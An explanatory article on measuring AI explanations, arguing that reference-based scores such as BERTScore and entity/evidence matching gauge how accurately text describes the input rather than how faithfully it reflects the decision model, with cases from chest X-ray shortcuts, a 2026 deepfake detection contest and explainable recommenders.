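# Explainability scores that measure accurate description of the input

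## Describing the input and describing the model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. It usually deals with models such as deep neural networks, whose millions or billions of numerical parameters don't show a reader why the model labelled one photograph a fake or one loan applicant a risk. Researchers therefore attach something more readable to the output, such as a few sentences of text, a heat map laid over an image, or a ranked list of input features. All of these are called "explanations", but the term is used loosely. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a word into which different people pack different meanings.

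Here, an explanation is any text, marking or list offered as the reason for a model's output. The decision model is the model that produced that output. It may produce the explanation itself, as a chatbot does when a user asks it to justify an answer, or a second system may produce it.

Suppose a detector labels a portrait as fake, and the explanation below it mentions a sixth finger on the left hand. If the hand has six fingers, the statement is true of the image. Input-description accuracy is how far an explanation's statements are true of the input, whatever the model did with it. Faithfulness is how far an explanation is true of the process by which the decision model reached its output. Here, faithfulness depends on whether the finger affected the verdict, which a reader can't determine by looking at the image.

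Researchers have made this distinction before. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations in tasks that combine images and text, includes a definition from Camburu, who warned against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand", which has nothing to do with how a particular model works. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, follow Biran and Cotton in separating the explanation of a model from the justification of its decision. A justification shows why the decision is sensible, and it can be excellent even if the model reached the decision in some other way.

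Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that most studies measure it through human ratings or through similarity to an explanation that a human wrote. The text or marking that an explanation is compared with is the reference explanation, which a person or a machine may have produced, and a reference-based score measures the similarity between the two. Plausibility overlaps with input-description accuracy but is not the same, since a fluent sentence about a shadow that is not in the picture may still convince a layperson.

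Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to measure because nobody can directly observe a network's decision process in a form that explanations could be checked against. Researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such proxies, treats their validation as an open problem.

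### The chest tube

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a classifier meant to flag X-rays that show a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so tubes and collapsed lungs mostly appeared together in the training images. The classifier learned to detect only the tube, so it flags every image that shows a tube and no others. A separate language model then receives each flagged image and writes a sentence for the radiologist about where the lung has pulled away from the chest wall.

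The hospital checks this text on 80 flagged images, all of which show a collapse. A radiologist writes a reference description for each. The text describes the visible collapse correctly in 72 images and puts it on the wrong side in the other eight, which gives a score of 72/80, or 0.90. The hospital announces that its classifier gives correct explanations nine times in ten.

An engineer now edits the tube out of all 80 images and leaves the lungs unchanged, and the classifier flags none of them. A radiologist who believed the text would have expected the classifier to keep flagging the images, because the collapse is still there, and would have been wrong in all 72 cases where the text described the image correctly. The 0.90 is a good result for the language model, which can find a collapsed lung, but it gives no information about the classifier.

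Real classifiers have had a milder form of this problem for years. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a chest X-ray model. The model often missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in patients without a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80% had a drain. The model's area under the ROC curve (roughly, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model had learned to detect signs of the collapse as well as drains. But an untreated collapse can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

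*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a real version of the editing step in the opposite direction, using an image-generating model to erase the collapse and keep the drain. The researchers needed edited images because real ones are scarce, and only 16 images in their test set had a drain and no collapse. A classifier trained on the same collection scored 93.3% on the ordinary test images and 17.9% on 628 edited ones, so it still reported a collapse in about four out of five edited images, though none contained one. A second classifier, trained to outline collapses and drains as well as to detect collapses, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7% on the same edits, which is evidence against clumsy editing as the explanation for the first classifier's drop.

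It is unclear whether newer systems that learn from images and text together avoid this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite earlier work in which six such models all performed better on X-rays with drains than on X-rays without. Their own test of one of the six, MedCLIP, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. That gap is hard to interpret because they inspected five images from the collapse-free part of the data and found drains in three that had been automatically labelled "no drain".

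### Swapping the decision model

The invented case suggests a general check, the model-swap test. The test is to replace the decision model with another that gives the same label for the same input, keep the explanation unchanged, and see whether the score can change.

In the hospital example, suppose the replacement classifier does use the edge of the lung and flags the same 80 images. The text and the radiologist's reference descriptions are unchanged, so the score is still 0.90. But now the flags stay when the engineer edits out the tubes, and the radiologist who believed the text predicts correctly in all 72 cases. The score is the same for both classifiers, even though the explanations were badly misleading about the first and appear sound for the second.

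Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the label, $e$ the explanation, $r(x)$ the reference and $m$ the decision model. A reference-based score has the form $S(e, r(x))$, or $S(e, r(x), y)$ if it also uses the label. Faithfulness must be a function $F(e, x, m)$. If two models $m$ and $m'$ both give the label $y$, a given explanation has the same $S$ for both, but $F$ may differ. This holds whether $S$ counts shared words, compares sentence embeddings or uses a language model's rating out of ten. Checking the formula's inputs is usually enough to show this without running a test.

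Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make probably the closest argument to this one in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Their principle of "model relativism" says that a measure should not always score the same explanation highest when the model changes. A "ground truth" that is fixed for each input breaks this principle, and they particularly criticize image studies that give a heat map a high score for covering the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. Their paper covers numerical feature-importance explanations for tabular data, so applying it to free text is an extension, but the logic does not depend on the format.

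They also show that taking the reference from the model itself is not always enough. For example, a model might add two features with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Six common agreement measures compare only which features rank highest, in what order or with what sign, so they give the same score to an explanation with weights 0.99 and 0.01, where one feature counts 99 times as much as the other, as to one with weights 0.99 and 0.98, where the two count almost equally.

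*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes an older, similar-looking test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the heat map changes. It tests the method that produces the explanation, while the model-swap test keeps the explanation fixed and tests the score.

Scores of this kind can also penalise faithful explanations, as well as reward unfaithful ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises cats by the grass around them. A heat map that correctly highlights the grass may score poorly against a reference that outlines the cat. If the score is meant to show why the model decided as it did, this is a failure of construct validity (how far a score measures the property it is said to measure). The problem does not arise if the score is presented as a measure of how accurately the explanation describes the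 image.

One possible objection comes from what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, which they found underlying much of the work on faithfulness: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, swapping one model for another that agrees with it might seem harmless. But the swap only requires agreement on the inputs in the test set. The tube-reading and lung-reading classifiers agree on 80 images and part company as soon as the tube is gone, so even someone who accepts the assumption has to conclude that they reason differently. (Jacovi and Goldberg set the assumption out without endorsing it, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it suits language models, which can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.)

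### When one model decides and explains

The argument is limited because it assumes that the text can stay the same while the decision model changes. This is a natural assumption when a separate system writes the text. But when a language model explains its own answer, replacing the model normally changes the explanation too, and the score can change as a result. The formula still has no term for the decision process. Models whose explanations match the reference well may still tend to give more faithful ones, but this would have to be tested empirically.

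There is a little evidence that plausibility and faithfulness go together. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had six versions of the Gemma-2 language model answer questions and then explain their answers. They estimated faithfulness with activation patching. They ran each model on a normal input and on an altered one that called for a different answer, then copied internal activations from the normal run into the altered run, one place at a time, and recorded how far each copy restored the original output. Doing this for both the answer and the explanation gives two maps of causal effects, and the faithfulness score is the similarity between them. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations, using human-written ones as a reference. Plausibility and faithfulness rose together on both tasks where they were compared.

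The correlation comes from only six models in one family, and the researchers urge caution. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better on both measures, so general capability could produce the correlation without any closer link between the two. The faithfulness measure is also open to question, because two maps can match when the same words drove both the answer and the explanation, even if the explanation misstates what those words did.

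Self-explanations seem to carry some information about the models that write them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), these explanations raised other models' accuracy at predicting the explaining model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. That gain does not show whether agreement with a reference identifies the informative explanations.

### The trouble with "descriptive accuracy"

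"Descriptive accuracy" would be a natural name for input-description accuracy, but the term already has other meanings in the literature. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures the relationships that a model has learned. The paper lists it alongside predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data) and relevancy (whether the result gives a particular audience any insight). Descriptive accuracy in this sense is nearly the opposite of accuracy about the input. It is close to a synonym for faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it as one.

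Computer-security researchers use the phrase for a specific calculation. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, take the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, set them to zero and record the score that the network $f$ still gives to its original class $c$:

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

If the explanation found the features that mattered, the score should fall quickly as $k$ grows, so a lower value is better despite the word "accuracy" in the name. On one Android malware detector, the area under this curve was 0.446 for the best explanation method and 0.891 for the worst. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) still uses the score this way, for intrusion detection. One weakness is that accuracy sometimes stayed high in that study after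 important features were removed, perhaps because related features held much the same information.

The hospital's text has an input-description accuracy of 0.90, but its descriptive accuracy in Murdoch and colleagues' sense is about as low as it could be, because the classifier learned nothing about lung edges. To apply the security version, someone would first have to turn the text into a region of the image. Blanking out the region around the collapse would not change the classifier's score, which is a bad result for the text, whereas blanking out the tube would lower the score at once.

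### Kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, so laypeople can take part. In one of their examples, forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality.

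An automatic reference-based score is a functionally-grounded proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the class of models in question, and they treat the choice of proxy as an open problem. Anyone who relies on a reference-based score therefore still has to show that a higher score correlates with something the user of an explanation needs.

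Other tests address those needs more directly. Simulatability tests, which grew out of forward simulation, measure how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the decision model's outputs. Counterfactual faithfulness tests check whether changing what the explanation cites, or fails to cite, affects the output as the explanation implies. Removing the chest tube was a test of this kind, and such tests need no human subjects. Decision studies measure whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, and they are application-grounded when both the people and the task are real.

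The model-swap test gives different results for these. If the lung-reader replaces the tube-reader, the results of the first two can change, provided the test includes inputs on which the classifiers differ. The results of a decision study on the original 80 images would stay the same, because the doctors would see the same pictures, flags and sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these maps because they would learn to distrust the ones that highlight punctuation, but they would know nothing about how the model reached its answers.

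## Explanation scores in deepfake detection

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. For years detectors returned only a label, "real" or "fake", and perhaps a probability. Newer ones add a few sentences about what looks wrong with the picture, and their developers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Many developers use a reference-based score. The organisers of a 2026 contest published their whole formula, so we can trace one such score from how the reference explanations were made to the final ranking.

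Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues ran a deepfake detection contest at the ACM Multimedia conference, described in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026). Teams received 450,000 training images and 110,000 validation images, and the organisers ranked them on another 200,000 whose labels they kept secret. For each image, a system had to submit a label and two explanations, a detailed "complex" one for technical users and a short "simple" one for everyone else. The organisers want explanations that allow users "to understand the reasoning behind a prediction". This requires explanations to be faithful to the system's reasoning, so it is fair to ask whether the contest's score measures faithfulness.

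### Where the reference explanations come from

The contest took its images and reference explanations from *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 470,000 real and 530,000 manipulated images built by many of the contest's researchers. Each manipulated image starts as a real photograph. A language model captions it and proposes two to four edits, and an image-editing model carries them out. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) then compares the two pictures and lists the visible differences. Finally, a text-only model checks this list against the edit instruction and discards the picture if the edit is missing or if other changes outweigh it. This filter rejected 56.5% of about 609,000 candidates.

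A vision-language model writes the complex explanation using the fake image, the real original, the edit instruction and the list of differences. The prompt requires it to write "as if you ONLY saw the generated image" and to use the other material only to decide where to look. In one example, the edit instruction was to change a microphone label from "14" to "99". The model wrote that the "99" looked unnaturally sharp and flat next to the worn surface around it. The simple version is that the number looks like a white sticker.

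No detector is involved in writing the reference explanations. The model that writes them is told beforehand that the image is fake and roughly where the edit is. A detector might have flagged the microphone picture because of the digits, or because of a faint statistical trace that the editing software left across the whole image, but the reference would be the same in both cases. For real images, a model is likewise told that the photograph is genuine, and it cites wrinkles, scuffs and crumbs as evidence of authenticity.

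A detector could realistically rely on a statistical trace. In the XPlainVerse paper, Narang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features of three standard vision models. The classifiers separated real from fake images well in training but fell to near chance on pictures from unfamiliar editing software. Larger models had the same trouble. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.6-7B had an F1 of 96.22% on familiar editing software and 25.14% on unfamiliar software. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the model flags.) The researchers conclude that the models had learned artifacts specific to each editing program instead of visible problems such as implausible lighting or misplaced boundaries. The references describe the visible problems, so a detector that relies on hidden traces is in the same position as the classifier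 that detected chest tubes.

The references may still be good descriptions of the images. Twelve people, who also saw the real original beside each fake, wrote explanations for 2,000 of the fakes. When evaluators compared a sample of these with the machine-written explanations, they preferred the machine's 61.8% of the time and the human's 30.0%.

### The scoring formula

The contest compares texts in two ways. BERTScore starts by using a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Let the explanation have $n$ tokens with vectors $u_i$ and the reference $m$ tokens with vectors $v_j$, all scaled to length one. Then

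$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_i u_i \cdot v_j, \qquad \text{BERTScore-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A paraphrase can get a high BERTScore without repeating the reference's words, but so can a text that merely discusses a similar picture in similar language. In the XPlainVerse tests, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B had a detection F1 of 5.43% without fine-tuning, so it missed nearly all the fakes. Its complex explanations still had a BERTScore of 0.593. The best fine-tuned model reached 0.703, which suggests that only a narrow part of the scale is informative.

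Narang and colleagues introduced two further scores because BERTScore does not measure whether an explanation identifies the right evidence. A language model extracts "diagnostic entities" (the things cited as evidence) and "evidence claims" (what is supposedly wrong with them) from both the explanation and the reference. The same model then checks which items from the explanation also appear in the reference (precision) and which items from the reference also appear in the explanation (recall). The entity score and the evidence score are the F1 values for the entities and the claims.

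In the paper's worked example, someone has edited a large sign to read CITY PARK. The reference explanation mentions two entities, the letters and the metal bars that support them, and makes three claims: the letters look flat, they fit badly with the supports, and the bars seem to pass through them. An explanation in which the letters "look like they are floating" and the bars go through them covers everything and scores 1.00 on both measures. An explanation that mentioned only the letters and said their spacing was uneven would have an entity precision of 1 and an entity recall of 1/2, for an entity score of 0.67, but its evidence score would be zero.

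The evidence score separates models better than BERTScore does. Qwen-3.5-4B scored 0.069 without fine-tuning and 0.371 with it. But the checking model receives only the two texts, not the image or anything from the detector. If the letter spacing really were uneven, the second explanation would be true but would still score zero. So the score is indirect even as a measure of how accurately an explanation describes the input, because it treats one list of flaws as complete.

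The organisers combine six scores. $B_c$ and $B_s$ are the average BERTScores of the complex and simple explanations. $L_s$ is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how simple the language of the simple explanation is. $G_{ent}$ and $G_{evid}$ are the average entity and evidence scores of the complex explanations. $D$ is the detection score, the mean of the F1 scores for fakes and real images.

$$E_s = 0.7B_s + 0.3L_s, \qquad E_{ref} = \frac{B_c + E_s}{2}, \qquad E_{LLM} = \frac{G_{ent} + G_{evid}}{2}$$

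$$E_{exp} = 0.4E_{ref} + 0.6E_{LLM}, \qquad M = \frac{D + E_{exp}}{2}$$

Multiplying this out shows how much each part counts:

$$M = 0.50D + 0.15G_{ent} + 0.15G_{evid} + 0.10B_c + 0.07B_s + 0.03L_s$$

The detector affects the score only through $D$, which depends solely on the detector's labels. The other five terms depend on the submitted texts, and no term links the texts to the labels.

### One model decides and another writes

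The entry that came third shows what this allows. Filippov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, report $B_c = 0.7004$, $B_s = 0.6509$, $L_s = 0.9726$, $G_{ent} = 0.4987$ and $G_{evid} = 0.3932$, with a detection score of 0.9340. The formula gives

$$E_s = 0.7(0.6509) + 0.3(0.9726) = 0.74741$$

$$E_{ref} = \frac{0.7004 + 0.74741}{2} = 0.72391, \qquad E_{LLM} = \frac{0.4987 + 0.3932}{2} = 0.44595$$

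$$E_{exp} = 0.4(0.72391) + 0.6(0.44595) = 0.55713, \qquad M = \frac{0.9340 + 0.55713}{2} = 0.74557$$

These agree with the published explanation score of 0.5571 and final score of 0.7456.

The system that earned these scores uses separate models for detection and explanation. A detector built from seven vision networks calculates the probability that the image is fake and compares it with a threshold. If the verdict is "fake", the image goes to a copy of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B that the team trained to write about fakes. If the verdict is "real", it goes to another copy, trained to write about real images. The selected copy analyzes the image again, using nothing from the detector except the verdict, and writes the complex explanation. A text-only model then shortens it.

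In the model-swap test, replacing the detector with any other that gives the same verdicts would leave the explanation score at 0.5571, because each image would still go to the same writer, which would produce the same text. A list of 200,000 stored labels could also replace the detector without changing the score.

Filippov and colleagues list as a key limitation that the language model serves mostly as an attachment to the detector and "does not participate in the authenticity decision". The model also doesn't check the detector's evidence.

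The team also used the reference explanations to train the detector. One model extracted the flaws that the references mentioned, another located them in the pictures, and the detector learned to mark those regions as well as to classify the image. On the validation images, this raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.8975 to 0.9139. This makes it more likely that the detector uses some of the flaws that the references describe. But the writer never receives the detector's map of suspicious regions, so it cannot report which regions mattered in a given picture.

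The University of Ljubljana's team chose a similar design, described in *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (Dragar, Peer and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a single vision-language model to decide and explain together. It missed 44.8% of the fakes in a set of 2,000 validation images and began 65% of its explanations with a stock opening for real images. A separate detector was much better at deciding, scoring 0.972 against the joint model's 0.772 on another 1,000 images. The team therefore let the detector decide and gave the image and the verdict to the model that writes the explanations. When the verdict is wrong, that model produces evidence for the wrong class.

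The team also gave the writer the correct label for each of the 2,000 images, and its BERTScore rose from 0.698 to 0.733. The gain came entirely from having the correct conclusion to argue for, because the team added no information about how a detector reaches its verdicts.

BERTScore and the grounding scores also ranked this entry quite differently. It had the highest complex BERTScore on the contest's leaderboard, 0.712, but ranked only 17th for detection. The organisers had left the entity and evidence scores out during the contest because they required too much computation. When the Ljubljana team calculated them afterwards, the entry got 0.390 for entities and 0.300 for evidence, lower than any of the five finalists. Some of that gap probably comes from explanations written for wrong verdicts.

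Both teams trained their simple-explanation models directly on the contest's formula for $E_s$, and neither is sure that this helped readers. Dragar and colleagues found that the references already favoured comparisons with stickers and dolls. After the training, their model overused these comparisons and wrote shorter, more repetitive texts, yet its simple-explanation score rose from 0.677 to 0.730. Filippov and colleagues doubt that their near-perfect simplicity score means ordinary users would find the text much more useful.

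Unlike some other entries, the fifth-place system fed the detector's internal features, at several scales, into its language model, according to Narang and colleagues. Its entity and evidence scores, 0.4467 and 0.3436, were the lowest among the finalists. The systems differed in too many ways to conclude that the features lowered its scores, but linking the text more closely to the detector clearly did not guarantee high ones.

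### How far people agree

The winning team, Pixel Sleuth, had an entity score of 0.5280 and an evidence score of 0.4205. For comparison, the XPlainVerse researchers had five annotators independently describe the same ten fakes and scored their explanations against each other, which gave 0.50 for entities and 0.44 for evidence. By these numbers, the winning system agreed with its references about as well as people agree with each other, so its scores are better than they look as marks out of 1.

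The comparison is loose. The annotators' sample was only ten images, all fakes, whereas the contest average includes 90,000 real images. The annotators could also see the original photograph, which the contestants' systems could not. But the contestants had hundreds of thousands of reference explanations to learn what the reference writers tend to mention and how they word it. The annotators did not have this advantage, and their references were written by other people with their own habits.

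Still, the annotators' figures suggest that careful people comparing the same two pictures mention different flaws quite often, and most of those flaws may be real. An evidence score of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the claims are false. Dragar and colleagues similarly point out that the contest has only one reference for each image, so a system can lose marks for plausible evidence that the reference omits.

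### Giving the language model the detector's features

*Explaining Without Forgetting* (Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris, November 2026) tests a closer connection between detection and explanation. Its system, EwF, uses an existing deepfake detector without changing it. A small network converts the detector's internal features, one image location at a time, into extra input for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B, which produces both the verdict and the explanation.

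The explanations come from DD-VQA, a dataset of 2,968 face images with 14,782 question-and-answer pairs. Three annotators per image wrote answers about whether the whole face, or a part such as the nose or mouth, looks real or fake, and why. The main scores compare wording. BLEU-4 measures how many of the sequences of one to four words in an answer also occur in the reference answers. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

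The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, without detector features, on detection data, on explanation data and on both to see what each kind of training contributes. The table shows the results on lightly compressed images, along with those of EwF built on three detectors.

| System | Training data | Verdict accuracy | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | none added | 0.4587 | 0.0406 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | detection only | 0.8471 | 0.0783 |
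| Qwen3-VL-4B | explanation only | 0.7479 | 0.5730 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | both | 0.8099 | 0.5425 |
| EwF with SwinV2 | both | 0.9463 | 0.6796 |
| EwF with XceptionNet | both | 0.9711 | 0.6457 |
| EwF with EfficientNet-B4 | both | 0.9669 | 0.6202 |

The version trained only on detection was right more often than the one trained only on explanations, but its BLEU-4 was about one seventh as high. After detection training the model answers with a bare verdict, such as "The image looks fake", so there is hardly any text to match. Its low score therefore reflects missing explanations and is little evidence of bad ones. Comparing the third and fourth rows is fairer because both versions write explanations. Adding detection data made the verdicts more accurate and lowered BLEU-4 slightly, but ROUGE-L rose from 0.7153 to 0.7301, so the evidence from this pair is mixed.

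The last three rows are the best evidence in this literature for a real link between detection and explanation. With the same training data, every version of EwF had a clearly higher BLEU-4 than Qwen3-VL-4B alone. The gains on CIDEr, another score for overlap with the references, were statistically significant for all three detectors at both levels of image compression. EwF's verdicts also follow the detector's closely, so the language model evidently uses the features it receives. The two agreed 88.0% to 98.8% of the time on the DD-VQA test images, and EwF repeated 82% to 98% of the detector's mistakes on videos from unfamiliar datasets.

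This doesn't show that the text reports why the detector reached its verdict. The features raised verdict accuracy from 0.81 to about 0.95 or more, and a correct verdict improves the text score by itself, because the reference answers list defects for fake faces and ordinary features for real ones. The Ljubljana team saw the same effect when it supplied correct labels. Accuracy can't fully explain the scores, though, since the EwF version with the least accurate verdicts has the highest BLEU-4. The features may also help the language model find flaws that are really in the picture. That would improve its description of the face without showing whether those flaws, or something else in the features, determined the verdict.

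Some published examples show that an explanation's wording can depend only loosely on the detector. When asked about the skin in one fake face, EwF and a version of Qwen3-VL-4B without detector features gave identical answers, citing overly smooth skin, stains, and unnaturally bright and dark patches. Any text score must rate the two answers equally, though only EwF had access to a detector. In another example, EwF's answer and the reference answer both describe a nose as fake and share most of their wording, but the reason given in the reference is that the nose lacks pores and fine lines, while EwF's reason is that it is curved.

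Apostolidis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how faithfully the explanations reflect the detector's evidence, and that agreement between the verdicts does not establish how faithful the explanations are.

### Asking experts

Human ratings avoid some of the problems of comparing wording. *Omni-Fake* (2026) presents a dataset of more than a million images, audio clips, videos and talking-head videos, along with a model, Omni-Fake-R1, that labels them, marks the manipulated part and writes an explanation. Li, Huang and colleagues scored the explanations against references using ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. They also asked ten experts to rate a sample on a five-point scale for factual correctness and for usefulness to auditors without specialist training.

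Omni-Fake-R1 had the highest average ratings of the systems Li and colleagues compared, and the ratings correlated well with cosine similarity. They take this as evidence that cosine similarity can be a convenient substitute for human judgement. That seems reasonable for predicting what experts will think of an explanation. But an expert can judge factual correctness by comparing the text with the picture or recording, so that rating measures how accurately the text describes the input, probably better than overlap with a single reference does. A usefulness rating is only an opinion about whether the text would help, which is weaker evidence than a study of users' decisions.

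One of their experiments suggests that the explanations can improve more or less independently of the verdicts. When they removed the explanation-related terms from the reward used in the last stage of training, the explanations became substantially less similar to the references, while detection hardly changed. They infer that this stage mainly shapes the explanations and not the labels. It is unclear exactly what they removed, because the reward formula in the paper has terms for format, detection and location but none for explanation. If their reading is right, though, the model would have reached most of the same verdicts without this stage.

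## Explanation scores in recommendation, medical imaging, driving and text classification

Before the deepfake contest, researchers working on product recommendation, chest X-rays, self-driving cars and hate speech were already scoring explanations against references made by people who had no access to the decision model. The explanations vary more than the scoring method. Software calculates a heat map from the classifier's activations, so a different classifier usually gets a different map. A written sentence may not depend on the model whose output it accompanies.

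### Customer reviews as explanations

A recommender system predicts how much a user will like an item, often as a rating from one to five stars. An explainable recommender also writes a sentence giving the reason for its prediction. Researchers need correct explanations for training and testing, but nobody has a record of a recommender's true reasons, so they generally use customers' reviews. If a guest gave a hotel five stars and praised the service, the sentence of praise becomes the reference explanation for the system's prediction.

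The recommender predicts the rating without seeing the review. It may predict five stars because guests with similar histories liked the hotel, or because this guest rates everything highly. The review can show why the guest was satisfied, but not why the system predicted five stars. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that the practice "conflates a user's opinion with the system's reasoning". Of the 20 earlier systems they list, 19 were scored with BLEU or ROUGE for overlap with the review's wording.

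Other scores compare features, meaning the aspects of the item that a text mentions, such as service or location. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, give the formulas. If the generated text mentions the features in set $S$ and the real review mentions those in set $T$, then

$$\text{feature precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{feature recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

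*On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) gives an example of how far word overlap and feature scores can diverge. The review reads "I love this hotel because it has great service", and the system writes the same sentence with "cookies" in place of "service". Eight of the nine words match, so the word overlap is 0.89, but feature precision and recall are both zero. A system that wrote "service" would get full marks on all three, whether or not service influenced the predicted rating.

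The feature matching ratio is used for systems that write a sentence about a given feature, which some of them receive as an extra input. It is the share of sentences in which that feature appears. Xie and colleagues point out that the feature usually comes from the reference review. *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations* (Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski, 2023) lists the ratio under "explainability". On Yelp restaurant reviews, the ratio was 0.08 for a system called PETER and 0.87 for PETER+, a version that receives the feature, but the higher figure mostly shows that PETER+ uses the word it was given.

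### Checking the text against the predicted rating

An explanation for a one-star prediction should at least be negative. Raczyński and colleagues read 200 of PETER+'s explanations from each of three datasets and judged whether each one suited the predicted rating. They found that 60% did for Amazon films, 65% for Yelp and 82.5% for TripAdvisor hotels. In one case the system predicted the lowest rating for a film but wrote that the cast was very good. PETER+'s feature matching ratios on these datasets were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.91, so the ratio doesn't detect this kind of error.

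The references in these datasets have the same problem. They are short sentences extracted automatically from longer reviews, and only 70% to 74% of them matched the customer's own rating. A system that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect overlap score, even though more than a quarter of its explanations would not match the ratings.

Xie and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate a rating from a text alone and compared its estimates with the recommenders' predictions. They conclude that the generated texts generally match the predicted ratings. However, the paper reports the same error, to two decimal places, for three quite different systems on each dataset, which is odd enough to make this result hard to rely on.

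Their other test was harder for the systems. They took reviews with four or five stars, had a language model rewrite them as negative reviews, and checked which version the recommender's text generator rated as more likely. Random choice would pick the original half the time. PETER rated the original as more likely 60.3% of the time for films, 47.3% for hotels and 49.4% on Yelp. For PEPLER, which is built on the language model GPT-2, the figure ranged from 70.0% for films to 21.0% on Yelp. Xie and colleagues conclude that the link between text and rating is brittle. The test is indirect, since a generator might rate a rewritten sentence as more likely just because its wording is more common.

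Sani and colleagues compared the tone of explanations with the predicted rating for six earlier systems and their own, FIRE. Unlike most of the earlier systems, FIRE matched tone to rating across the whole range, largely because the prompt for its text-writing model includes the predicted rating class (positive, neutral or negative).

Even a perfect match in tone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, though a mismatch can expose a bad one. If another recommender predicts the same ratings for other reasons, the same texts will match just as well, so this check also fails the model-swap test.

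FIRE does use the decision model to produce its explanations. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and software groups them into categories. A classifier predicts the rating class from how often each category appears and the ratings that went with it. SHAP, a method from game theory that gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction, then identifies the most influential categories. Finally, a language model turns these into a sentence. Changing the classifier could therefore change the influential categories and the explanation.

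The alignment scores in the same paper, though, measure how often the explanation names the same user need and the same item feature as the customer's review. On TripAdvisor, FIRE matched the need in 56% of cases and the feature in 24%. The best earlier system, PRAG, matched 46% and 22%, and it beat FIRE on item features on Yelp, 29% to 26%. An explanation that correctly reports that a hotel's location determined the prediction would still count as a mismatch if the guest's review was about breakfast. FIRE's low feature score may therefore mean that it explains badly, or only that the classifier relies on things guests don't mention.

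### More careful comparisons with the same references

In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) made the comparison with reviews stricter by using a language model to break Amazon reviews into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and check each generated statement against them. Across six systems and five product categories, BERTScore was between 0.81 and 0.90, but average statement precision was between 4.38% and 32.88%. The generated texts shared general vocabulary with the references but mostly made different claims.

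This is good evidence against relying on BERTScore, but a true statement counts as wrong under the stricter score if the single reference omits it, as with the deepfake contest's evidence score. A system with 100% precision would have predicted what the customer was going to write, but that doesn't reveal why it recommended the jumper.

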